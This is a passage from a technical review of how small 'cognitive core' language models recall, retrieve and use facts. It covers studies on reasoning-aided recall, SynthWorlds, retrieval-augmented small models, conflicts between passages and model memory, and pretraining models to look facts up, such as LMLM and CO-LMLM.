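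Writing before answering also helps with one-step questions. *Thinking to Recall* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off, so it could compare the same weights in both settings. It used 1,000 questions from each of two factual quizzes, without web access, and sampled 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, every model was more likely to get at least one of several attempts right on both quizzes, and on one quiz that likelihood almost doubled for Qwen3-32B. The models had evidently stored many facts that they could not recall when answering directly.

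The researchers found two causes. The first is the extra tokens themselves, regardless of their content. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one quiz and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. The extra tokens seem to give the network more rounds of computation before it has to answer. As the filler grew, the benefit levelled off and then shrank, with the decline on the first quiz starting at about 2,000 tokens.

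The second cause is that recalling related facts helps a model recall the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the facts from that reasoning, without the statement that revealed the answer. Across both quizzes, supplying such lists recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

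Misremembered facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. The researchers used a search tool to check the intermediate facts in the reasoning. On one quiz, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every intermediate fact was correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was wrong. On the other, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce more wrong intermediate facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. In a simulation, keeping only answers whose intermediate facts had passed the check raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on the first quiz and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on the second. This is a reason for a small core to look up the intermediate facts as well as the final one.

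Weaker models gained more from reasoning, but this may not hold for small cores, because the comparison covers only three models and the weakest has 32 billion parameters. It also measures gains relative to the starting score, so a model that starts low can show a large gain from a few extra correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that small models often abandon correct answers when they reason, so a core with a billion parameters may gain less than Qwen3-32B did.

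### The same questions in a real and an invented world

Ordinary tests can't show whether a model read a fact in the supplied document or already knew it. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built a test that can. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, renamed the people, places and organisations, and shifted the dates. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote more than 6,000 encyclopedia-style pages about the renamed world, and the researchers made a second set by putting the real names back. The two sets have the same sentences and links, but a model's knowledge of real people and places helps only with the second.

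Each of the 1,200 questions combines two to four facts from different pages. One asks where the chairperson of Princess Sirindhorn's family lives. To answer it, a model has to find her family, then its chairperson, then his residence.

The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20b. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

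| What the model could use | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | gpt-oss-20b, real | gpt-oss-20b, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 17.1 | 1.6 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| Repeated searches while reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 30.7 | 18.4 |
| Ten pages, including all the right ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | 66.4 | 76.7 |

When given all the right pages, the models did no better in the real world than in the invented one. GPT-5-mini did about equally well in both, while gpt-oss-20b scored ten points higher in the invented world and gpt-oss-120b about nine. Gu and colleagues suggest that what the models remember about real people and places distracts them from the page. This result is better evidence for Karpathy's view of memory as a distraction than his own story about nanochat. The scoring may explain part of the difference, though, because a model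 that knows a real person under another name may use that name and lose points.

Searching changed the result. After one search, GPT-5-mini scored twice as high in the real world as in the invented one. The question about Orla's mother shows why a single search often fails: it contains Orla's name, so a search can find her page, but it doesn't contain Tess's name, which is what a search needs to find the page with the birthplace. Repeated searches let a model read Orla's page, learn Tess's name and search again. They narrowed the gap between the worlds for all four models with reported scores. (The scores of gpt-oss-20b fell in both worlds because it had trouble following the format the method required.)

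The search program found fewer of the needed pages in the invented world than in the real one. With GPT-5-mini, its first five results included 45.0 percent of them in the invented world and 56.1 percent in the real one. The program uses language models, which may be better at connecting names that appeared in their training data. The invented world is the more realistic guide for a company that wants to search its own documents, which are full of names that no model was trained on.

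### When one fact is in the prompt and the other in the weights

In practice, a model can combine what it reads with what it remembers when a search is incomplete. Suppose it is asked where Orla's mother was born, and the search finds only the page stating that her mother is Tess. The model can still answer if it remembers where Tess was born, and writing out the first step leaves a direct question about Tess. If the search finds only Tess's birthplace, the model has to recall that Orla's mother is Tess before it can tell that the page is relevant. That should work if it learned the fact in that direction, but if it learned only that Tess's daughter is Orla, it may fail to recall the fact because of the reversal curse.

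None of these experiments tests the split directly by supplying one fact and withholding the other. The closest is SynthWorlds with repeated searches, where Gemini 2.0 Flash found 60.6 percent of the needed pages in the real world and 57.5 percent in the invented one, but its answers scored 46.8 and 38.3. The model may have used its memory to fill in for some missing pages. But a question that needs several pages can fail if any one of them is missing, so a small difference in pages found can also cause a larger difference in scores.

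If memory does fill such gaps, an ordinary small model with a search tool has an advantage over a core that stores almost no facts. But the ordinary model can also fill a gap with something false, without showing which parts of its answer came from the page.

### Knowing where to look

Gu and colleagues also had models travel from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. In one version the model saw only the links, and in the other it could read each page it visited. Reading the pages helped much more in the invented world than in the real one, but all six models tested still reached the target less often in the invented world, by 9.1 to 21.7 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-5-mini, which succeeded 52.3 percent of the time in the real world and 30.6 percent in the invented one.

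Here the useful facts are about pages the model hasn't opened yet. In one real-world run, a model looking for the Brussels area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably lead to pages about Brussels, though no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini mentioned names that weren't on any page it had visited in 48 percent of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35 percent when it could read the pages.

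Once the right facts are in the prompt, models can therefore reverse a relation, draw a simple deduction, and chain two to four facts from a few pages at least as well as they could with facts stored in their weights. This holds for models about as capable as GPT-5-mini, and less securely for much smaller ones. Models that store fewer facts are worse at choosing what to look up, because a model uses what it already knows to guess where the answer might be. A core could make up for some of this by searching more often, or by using a store that links related entries, such as Orla's to her mother's.

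Gu and colleagues changed only names and dates to create their invented world, so the models could still use much of the knowledge in their weights, such as what a university, a doctoral adviser or a head of state is. Their results support a core that keeps common knowledge and looks up specific facts, but offer little support for one that must also look up common knowledge, such as what a mother is.

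## Can small models make good use of the facts they retrieve?

They can, if the store contains a passage that answers the question and the model has been trained to read retrieved passages. Without that training, small models miss answers that are in the passage and get questions wrong that they would have answered correctly with no retrieval. A lookup can fail in three ways: the search can return the wrong passage, the model can fail to extract the answer from the right one, or the model can misjudge whether to believe what it reads. Some of the most pessimistic studies of small models attribute to poor extraction failures that were probably caused by the search.

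### A study in which retrieval made small models worse

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact. Four of the models were tested on all 1,000 questions, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was tested on fewer.

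Each model first answered from its weights alone. Pandey counted a question as known to a model if the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer, and as unknown otherwise. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 18.5 percent of the questions were known. The models then answered again with passages from a search program, and once more with an "oracle" passage guaranteed to contain the answer. Pandey found oracle passages for 756 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those questions.

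| Questions | Passages supplied | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | From search | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown | Oracle | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known | From search | 0.0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known | Oracle | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

So the 7B model answered only 14.6 percent of its unknown questions with the answer supposedly in front of it, and it lost more than 40 percent of the answers it had known. (The 360M model knew only 11 questions, so its figures for known questions mean little.) Pandey combined the gains and losses in one formula:

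net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

With searched passages, the 7B model gains 6.5 points on unknown questions (0.815 × 8.0) and loses 9.5 on known ones (0.185 × 51.2), a net loss of about 3 points. With oracle passages it gains 11.9 and loses 7.7, a net gain of 4.2. By construction, scores on known questions can only fall and scores on unknown ones can only rise, so both would move somewhat even if the passages only changed the model's wording, and only the total shows whether retrieval helped.

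Changing the instructions made little difference. On a 200-question sample, the 3B model got 12.0 percent right when Pandey told it to rely on the passages and 12.5 percent when told to use them only if they helped. With no passages at all, it got 19.5 percent right. Pandey concluded that models of this size mostly ignore what they retrieve, and that better search would not fix this.

### What the oracle passages probably contained

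In this study, an oracle passage is any passage that contains the answer as a string of text. For a question about which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, any passage with the word "Denmark" would qualify, including one about a Danish football club. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context, and Pandey classed this as a refusal to extract an available answer. But if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber only in connection with another musical, the refusal was correct.

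Pandey's store makes such accidental matches likely. It held about 2 percent of English Wikipedia, chosen in effect at random by article title, so the article that best answers a question had roughly a 1 in 50 chance of being there. Other articles do repeat some of the same facts, but probably not often enough to supply real support for 75.6 percent of the questions. The search results also suggest that many matches were accidental. Pandey's better search program ranks passages by relevance, and its first 20 results included one with the answer string for 38.2 percent of the Natural Questions items and 30.6 percent of the HotpotQA ones. For more than half of the questions with an oracle passage, the program had apparently ranked that passage below twentieth, so many of these passages were probably about something else.

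Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer incidentally, and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15 percent changed accuracy by at most one point. But if about half of the passages were irrelevant, dropping 15 percent would leave most of the irrelevant ones in.

The scoring also lowered the figures. An answer that says "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and adds when it was chosen counts as wrong because it does not exactly match "Canberra". Accepting answers like this raises the 7B model's score from 14.6 percent to about 21. It may also shrink the losses on known questions, since models given a passage tend to open with "According to the context", which fails the match. Pandey also compressed the four smaller models to 4 bits per weight, which can make a model worse. This probably matters little, because the uncompressed Llama model showed the same pattern, falling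 from 24.0 percent without passages to between 16.5 and 17.5 percent with them. But Llama searched the same small store, and Pandey gave it no oracle passages.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come close to a controlled check in *Search-R1*. They tested the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on the same two question sets, also with exact-match scoring, but searched all of Wikipedia and supplied three passages.

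| Question set | 3B alone (%) | 3B with passages (%) | 7B alone (%) | 7B with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.6 | 34.8 | 13.4 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 14.9 | 25.5 | 18.3 | 29.9 |

Here retrieval more than tripled the 3B model's score on Natural Questions, matching the 7B model's. The two experiments differ in prompts and other details, but the most obvious difference is that one store held nearly all the answers and the other held few.

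Pandey's study still shows what can happen when a search returns nothing useful. Irrelevant passages made small models lose about half of the answers they already knew. A reasoning core would lose fewer answers this way than an ordinary small model, because it would know few to begin with. In Pandey's formula, the loss term approaches zero as the share of known questions does.

### Passages that do support the answer

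*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, defined the condition that Pandey's oracle was meant to meet. A context is sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a researcher can apply it without knowing the right answer.

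On 115 hand-labelled examples, a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the context was sufficient to answer the question 93 percent of the time. Pandey's method, checking whether the text contains the answer string, was right 81 percent of the time. When the string was present, the context was sufficient in 87 percent of cases. That is probably much better than Pandey's oracle did, but the contexts here were closely related to the questions.

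Joren and colleagues then sorted the errors of several 2024 models by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. When it was, the largest models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually answered correctly. Even then, smaller models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, often gave a wrong answer or none. The extraction problem therefore appeared in a model far bigger than any proposed core, though Gemma 2 had no special training for the task.

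The large models did worst when the context was insufficient. They tended to answer anyway, and did so more often when the prompt included retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 percent to 18.6 percent. With insufficient context, the leading models were still correct 35 to 62 percent of the time, which Joren and colleagues attribute mostly to what the models already knew. A core would not have that knowledge, so it would need to recognise an insufficient passage and search again.

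Sending a model more passages to be safe can also make its answers worse. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) tested six models, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, keeping the total length of the context fixed while varying the number of documents in it. Almost all did better with fewer documents, by 5 to 10 percent on average.

### Training small models to read

Pandey tested general chat models and expects that training small models specifically to use retrieved text would help. An earlier fine-tuning method, RAFT, had improved models' use of retrieved documents in this way. Two groups have since trained very small models almost entirely for this task.

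*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from Pleias, with about 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. To make the training data, the researchers took 3.1 million sets of excerpts from openly licensed documents, had another model write a question for each set, and generated worked answers that quote the excerpts word for word. They varied the number of sources because a model trained on a fixed number started inventing the missing ones when it was given fewer. In about 5 percent of cases, they swapped in an unrelated question to teach the models to decline to answer.

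Langlais and colleagues report that the models match general models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, with another language model judging the answers. But when asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife is, with sources that discuss the chess player but never mention a wife, the model still gives details of his biography without saying that the sources don't answer the question.

In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) adopted the phrase "cognitive core". They further trained the Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on about 3.25 million synthetic questions. Most questions need one Wikipedia paragraph, which the researchers mixed with similar-looking paragraphs from linked pages. For harder questions, they extracted a graph of facts from the text, picked a path through it, and had a model write a question that can only be answered by following that path, so the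 right answer was fixed in advance. The trained models analyse the question, note what each source contributes, combine the facts, and label the question answerable or unanswerable before answering.

The model's Hugging Face page, *OCC RAG 1.7B*, gives the developers' results. MuSiQue is a difficult multi-hop test, and ConFiQA checks whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. The memorisation ratio measures how much a model relies on its memory in such cases, so a lower ratio means the model is more faithful to the passage. The other columns are percentages, and the last is the share of unanswerable MuSiQue questions that the model declined to answer.

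| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | ConFiQA | Memorisation ratio | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC-RAG 0.6B | 57.6 | 36.6 | 79.9 | 5.2 | 86.9 |
| OCC-RAG 1.7B | 60.9 | 38.2 | 81.4 | 5.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning on | 60.9 | 30.7 | 70.4 | 8.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning on | 67.1 | 41.5 | 74.1 | 7.5 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 8.9 | 55.8 |
| Pleias-RAG 1.2B | 48.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 25.3 | 21.9 |

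A 600-million-parameter model answers more than half of the HotpotQA questions correctly, which suggests that models of this size can use what they read. The special training helped most with following the passage and declining unanswerable questions. The ordinary Qwen3 4B model still scores higher on the two multi-hop tests, so size seems to matter more for combining facts than for sticking to them.

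The comparison gives OCC-RAG some advantage, because Savkin and colleagues built its multi-hop training questions from paragraphs in MuSiQue's training set, so two of the columns test it on familiar material. The low scores for Pleias's model also conflict with Pleias's claims. Each developer tested its model against its rivals, but Pleias used a language model as judge, while Savkin and colleagues checked whether the answer string appeared in the output. Settling the ranking would take an independent test.

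### Training small models to search

In these tests the passages are already in the prompt, but a core would also have to decide what to look for. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to do this by reinforcement learning. The model reasons, writes a search query between two markers, and stops. A program runs the search and inserts the results into the context, and the model continues and can search again. The model gets a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference, and the training includes no examples of good searching. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method.

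The training text contains both the model's own words and the passages it retrieved. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages from the loss so that training adjusted the model only for what it had written itself. Without this step, the 7B model's average score across seven question sets fell from 43.1 to 34.3 percent.

The 7B model had scored 30.4 percent with ordinary retrieval, so learning to search added nearly 13 points. The 3B model gained less, rising from 27.0 to 32.5 percent in its better version. The smaller model nearly kept up when one good search was enough. On PopQA, which asks single-fact questions, the versions trained from base models scored 43.5 percent at 3B and 45.7 at 7B. On HotpotQA they scored 28.4 and 43.3, and on MuSiQue 4.9 and 19.6. (Starting from the chat version of the 3B model raised its MuSiQue score to 10.3, still below either 7B version.)

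That is a problem for a core of about a billion parameters, which would have to search more often than other models. The problem may be smaller today, because Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and small models have improved since. But VibeThinker-3B's gains in mathematics don't show whether small models have become better at using the facts they retrieve, since its developers did not teach it to search.

### A bigger store in place of a bigger model

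If small models mostly fail because the store lacks the answer, enlarging the store should help them. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Less LLM, More Documents* with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They divided about 264 million English web pages into 12 equal parts and let each model search one part, then two, and so on. Each model always received eight retrieved passages, however many parts it searched. The table shows how many parts each model needed to match the next larger model searching only one.

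| Smaller model → larger model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7B → 4B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4B → 8B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B → 14B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For models with at least 4 billion parameters, doubling or at most tripling the document store raised scores as much as moving up one model size. Smaller models needed far more documents, and adding documents helped them only up to a point. On every question set, the 0.6B model with all 12 parts of the store scored below the 4B model with one part. For all the models, the gains shrank quickly as the store grew and were hard to distinguish from noise after about five parts.

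Ning and colleagues also measured how well the models used what the search found. On Natural Questions, they took the questions a model got wrong on its own and calculated the percentage it got right with retrieval. They then divided this by the percentage of all questions for which the retrieved passages contained the answer. The ratio was highest, at about 42 percent, for the 1.7B and 4B models, and barely changed as the store grew. Adding documents helped by making the retrieved passages more likely to contain the answer, while the models' ability to extract it stayed about the same.

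The 42 percent is nearly three times what Pandey's 7B model managed with oracle passages, even though Ning and colleagues also identified passages by matching the answer string. Ning's passages came from a search for the question, so more of them were probably relevant. The 14B model had a lower ratio than the mid-sized ones, but this may not mean that it uses passages less well. It already answers more of the easy questions from memory, so the questions it needs retrieval for are harder.

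Judged by computation alone, adding a store of facts is better than using a larger model. The researchers estimate that searching one part of the collection takes about 7 million arithmetic operations per question, while writing the answer takes 1.7 trillion with the 0.6B model and 6.0 trillion with the 1.7B model. The estimate leaves out memory and disk space, the main resources a large store uses. Ning and colleagues also warn that retrieval may work differently with a company's private documents than with web pages that the models had probably seen in training.

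### When the passage and the weights disagree

A model that finds and reads the right passage still has to choose whether to rely on it. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how models of that time chose between a passage and the answer they had already given from memory when only one of the two was right.

| Model | Kept its correct answer against a wrong passage (%) | Followed a correct passage over its own wrong answer (%) |
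|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

All four models readily accepted correct passages, but they differed widely in how often they rejected wrong ones. GPT-4o replaced its correct answer with the passage's false one 60.8 percent of the time.

A core that always accepts the facts in its store would be right in these conflicts exactly as often as the store is. If the store is right in a share q of the conflicts, Claude Opus is right in 0.901q + 0.585(1 − q) of them. Claude's scepticism therefore makes it more accurate than such a core only when q is below about 0.86.

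How often the store is right when it disagrees with the model depends on how much the model knows. Suppose that 1 percent of the store's passages are wrong, and that its errors are unrelated to the model's. If a large model answers 95 percent of the questions correctly from memory, the store will be wrong and the model right in about 16 percent of their conflicts, so doubting the store does about as much good as harm. For a core that answers 20 percent correctly from memory, that figure is about 0.3 percent. Such a model should nearly always believe the store, provided that the store's errors are rare and accidental, because someone who plants false text can choose where the errors fall.

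It is less certain that models with fewer stored facts follow their sources more closely, though two results suggest they do. In Gu and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-20b answered better from pages about the invented world than from pages about the real one, and the "knowledgeless" models were better at reading than ordinary ones. But shrinking a model does not seem to be enough on its own. In Savkin and colleagues' tests, the memorisation ratio was 8.2 for the ordinary Qwen3 0.6B model, 8.3 for the 1.7B model and 7.5 for the 4B one. Their training lowered the 0.6B model's ratio to 5.2 by teaching it to rely less on its stored facts, most of which it presumably still held because it started from the same weights.

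A model that follows its sources more faithfully also accepts false ones more readily, because it treats accurate and inaccurate stores the same way. Savkin and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want with a passage claiming that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022. Asked who the first US president was, their 1.7B model answers de Gaulle, as does the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers George Washington. Savkin and colleagues count de Gaulle as the faithful answer and Washington as truthful but wrong for the task. That standard is reasonable for a system that has to summarise a contract, but much less so for one that answers a pupil's history question.

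A core that kept common knowledge, as in Karpathy's moderate version, could catch a claim as absurd as this one, because it would know that the United States had presidents long before 2022. It could not catch a wrong founding year for an obscure university, because nothing else it knows implies the right one. To catch that error, it would have to routinely check its source against a second one. CO-LMLM's short entries make errors even harder to catch, because a date fetched for the wrong battle looks just like the right one.

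## How can a model be trained to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Developers can insert a lookup before each specific fact in the pretraining text and leave the value it returns out of the loss. The model can then lower its loss by looking up the fact and copying it, and it gains little by storing it. Researchers at Cornell University have pretrained two series of models this way. These models answer factual questions much better than ordinary models of the same size when they have a store of facts attached, but without it they do no better on most tests, and often worse. All of the models are tiny, and none of the tests involves hard reasoning.

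### Earlier models with a fact memory

Researchers were already training language models together with an outside memory in 2020. REALM searched a document collection during pretraining. RETRO, from 2022, found passages similar to the text it was processing and fed them into the network through extra attention steps. *Facts as Experts* (2020) describes a model with a memory of knowledge-base triples, stored as vectors, that it could use to find an entity from its properties. Feldman and colleagues point out that most retrieval methods add outside text but leave the knowledge in the weights largely intact.

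### Written queries in LMLM

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. They called their models "large memory language models" (LMLMs), and later changed "large" to "limited". They give the example of a sentence about Napoleon's birth. They want the weights to hold the common knowledge that a person is born to a mother at some place and time, because it helps with many other sentences. The date, the town of Ajaccio and his mother's name help with almost no other sentences, so they want a database to hold those.

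To prepare the training text, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the lookups in a small set of passages. Because GPT-4o saw each whole passage, some of its queries relied on later text that a model writing from left to right would not yet have. The researchers therefore briefly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the marked passages and discarded the 10 percent of lookups whose entity or relation the model predicted least well. They then trained another copy of Llama on the remaining lookups and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million triples, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769).

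The table shows what the model reads during pretraining for "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", and which parts count towards the loss.

| Part of the training text | Content | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Marker that opens a lookup | | Yes |
| Query: entity, separator, relation | Napoleon, Birth Date | Yes |
| Marker that requests the value | | Yes |
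| Returned value | August 15, 1769 | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | | No |
| Original sentence resumes | August 15, 1769. | Yes |

The loss is the usual one, summed over fewer positions:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), for every position t except those of returned values and closing markers

The returned date stays in the context but is left out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it there. When the sentence resumes, the model must predict the date, but it can copy it from the context. If it copies the year with 99 percent confidence, the loss is only 0.01, so memorising the date would hardly lower the loss further. The loss includes the opening marker and the query, so the model learns when to look up a fact and what to search for.

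When the finished model writes a query, a separate program turns it into a vector and finds the most similar entry in the database. If no entry is similar enough, the program returns the word "unknown", which the models were never trained to handle. The matching has to be approximate because the annotator made up its own names for relations. The database has 8.5 million relation names, about one for every six triples, so the same relation probably appears under many names.

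Zhao and colleagues tested the largest LMLM, which has 382 million parameters, on FactScore. In this test, a model writes short biographies, another model splits them into single claims, and the score is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. The LMLM scored 31.9, against 14.0 for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0.

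In sample biographies of the footballer Ko Itakura, the ordinary 176-million-parameter model described him as an ancient settlement in Japan. The LMLM of the same size looked up his position and birth date and wrote both into its text. Later, when its sentence needed a date, the LMLM looked up which club he had joined instead. The store returned "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model supplied a date from its weights.

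Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on T-REx, where a model completes a sentence that is missing its final name or description. The 382-million-parameter LMLM got 58.1 percent right, compared with 52.0 percent for the ordinary model. They forced a lookup at every gap in this test, and on FactScore they raised the probability of the lookup markers, so neither score shows how well LMLM decides when to look something up on its own.

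### Queries without words in CO-LMLM

Feldman and colleagues wanted to avoid queries that must fit an entity-and-relation form. In CO-LMLM, the query is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that its last layer has computed from the text so far. After writing "Napoleon was born on", for example, the model produces a marker that opens a lookup. A program finds the key in the store closest to the hidden state at that marker and inserts the matching text, followed by a closing marker. The model then restates the date and continues writing.

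To train a model to look facts up, an annotator marks a span in the training text, such as "August 15, 1769", and writes a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The annotator also paraphrases the answer, for example as "15 August 1769", so that the model gets used to looked-up values whose wording differs from the surrounding text.

Training minimises two losses at once. The next-token loss resembles LMLM's:

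L_NTP = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), for every position t not in M

M contains the positions after each opening marker, up to and including the closing marker. M excludes the opening marker because the model has to learn to produce it.

The other loss, L_CL, trains the search. For each marked fact i, let fᵢ be the hidden state at the opening marker and qᵢ the hidden state at the end of the matching question, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product fᵢ·qᵢ measures their similarity, from −1 to 1. For a batch of B facts, the loss is

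L_CL = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log( exp(fᵢ·qᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(qᵢ·fᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(qᵢ·fₖ/τ) ) ]

The left-hand fraction compares a fact with every question in the batch, and the right-hand one compares a question with every fact. The constant τ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences. Suppose the hidden state after "Napoleon was born on" has a similarity of 0.80 with its own question and 0.75 with "When was Napoleon crowned?" If those were the only two questions, the left-hand fraction would be 67 percent and its contribution to the loss about 0.40. If training pushed the wrong question down to 0.50, the fraction would rise to 98.6 percent and the contribution would fall to about 0.01. Most of the pressure therefore goes into separating questions that are easy to confuse. The full objective is

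L = L_NTP + 0.25 × L_CL

To build the store, Feldman and colleagues run the trained model over the annotated text once more, saving the hidden state at each opening marker as a key and the marked span as its value. The questions are not stored, but in training they bring together the hidden states of passages that state the same fact in different words. If two articles mention Napoleon's birth, training moves both hidden states towards similar questions, so the hidden state from one article should retrieve the entry from the other.

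### Who decides what counts as a fact

Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate 60,000 documents, then trained two small models on those annotations to annotate the rest. They told Gemini to mark facts that a person might plausibly type into a search engine and skip what any educated adult would know. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg goes into the store, but the statement that Paris is the capital of France stays in ordinary text, where the model can memorise it. Letting the core keep such common knowledge is close to Karpathy's moderate version, which has a basic curriculum in the weights.

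The small annotators work fairly well. Feldman and colleagues checked 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles, mostly by having Claude Opus 5 grade them. The annotators found 97.4 percent of the facts, and 76.1 percent of the annotations had the right span, question and answer. Some of the errors were annotations of statements that needed no lookup, and training on these teaches the model to ask for facts when it doesn't need to.

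Any fact the annotators miss goes through the ordinary loss, and the model may memorise it. If they miss 2.6 percent of facts across Wikipedia, about 6 million mentions remain in the loss. Many of those facts probably appear elsewhere with a marker, but that does not undo the training on the unmarked copy.

### How CO-LMLM compares with ordinary models

The table compares models with 360 million parameters that Feldman and colleagues pretrained on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. All scores are percentages. The PopQA questions are about obscure people and things, and SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 hard factual questions. The store contains only facts from Wikipedia.

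| Setup | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| CO-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| CO-LMLM without its store | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| CO-LMLM with a forced lookup | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 | not tested |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 | not tested |
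| CO-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 | not tested |

CO-LMLM beats the ordinary model on every test, by a wide margin on all but T-REx. It also beats a variant trained on the same annotated text that writes its query as a plain-English question. That variant scored 7.5 on SimpleQA Verified. A hidden state can carry more of the surrounding context than a short question can.

CO-LMLM scores 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, and Feldman and colleagues point out that this is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard. But CO-LMLM could look things up in a store of 240 million facts, while the leaderboard scores are closed-book. The benchmark is a measure of parametric knowledge, according to its title, and CO-LMLM's closed-book score is 0.5. The useful comparison is with other small models that can look things up, and CO-LMLM's lead over them is much smaller. SmolLM2,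 an ordinary 360-million-parameter model trained on far more text, went from 1.4 to 17.9 with plain RAG.

RAG scores clearly higher than CO-LMLM on T-REx and TriviaQA, but lower on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. On T-REx, the ordinary model with RAG scores 86.4, against 54.5 for CO-LMLM. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap with LMLM. OpenAI's 355-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 75.8 on T-REx with four Wikipedia passages in its context, while an LMLM of that size scored 58.7. They suspect that the search often returns the sentence that the model has to complete. On TriviaQA, a passage that mentions several related things may help more than a single name. The RAG system in both comparisons used a simple keyword search, so a better search would probably raise its scores.

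Using the two together worked best in Feldman and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a core need not choose between short facts and passages.

### What the model can do without its store

Feldman and colleagues tested what CO-LMLM's weights still hold by effectively preventing it from producing lookup markers, so that it had to answer in plain text. Its T-REx score fell to 33.3, against 50.5 for the ordinary model, and its TriviaQA score was half the ordinary model's. A version pretrained only on Wikipedia fell to 27.4 on T-REx, against 46.3 for its ordinary counterpart. The gap on PopQA was small because even the ordinary models store little about obscure subjects.

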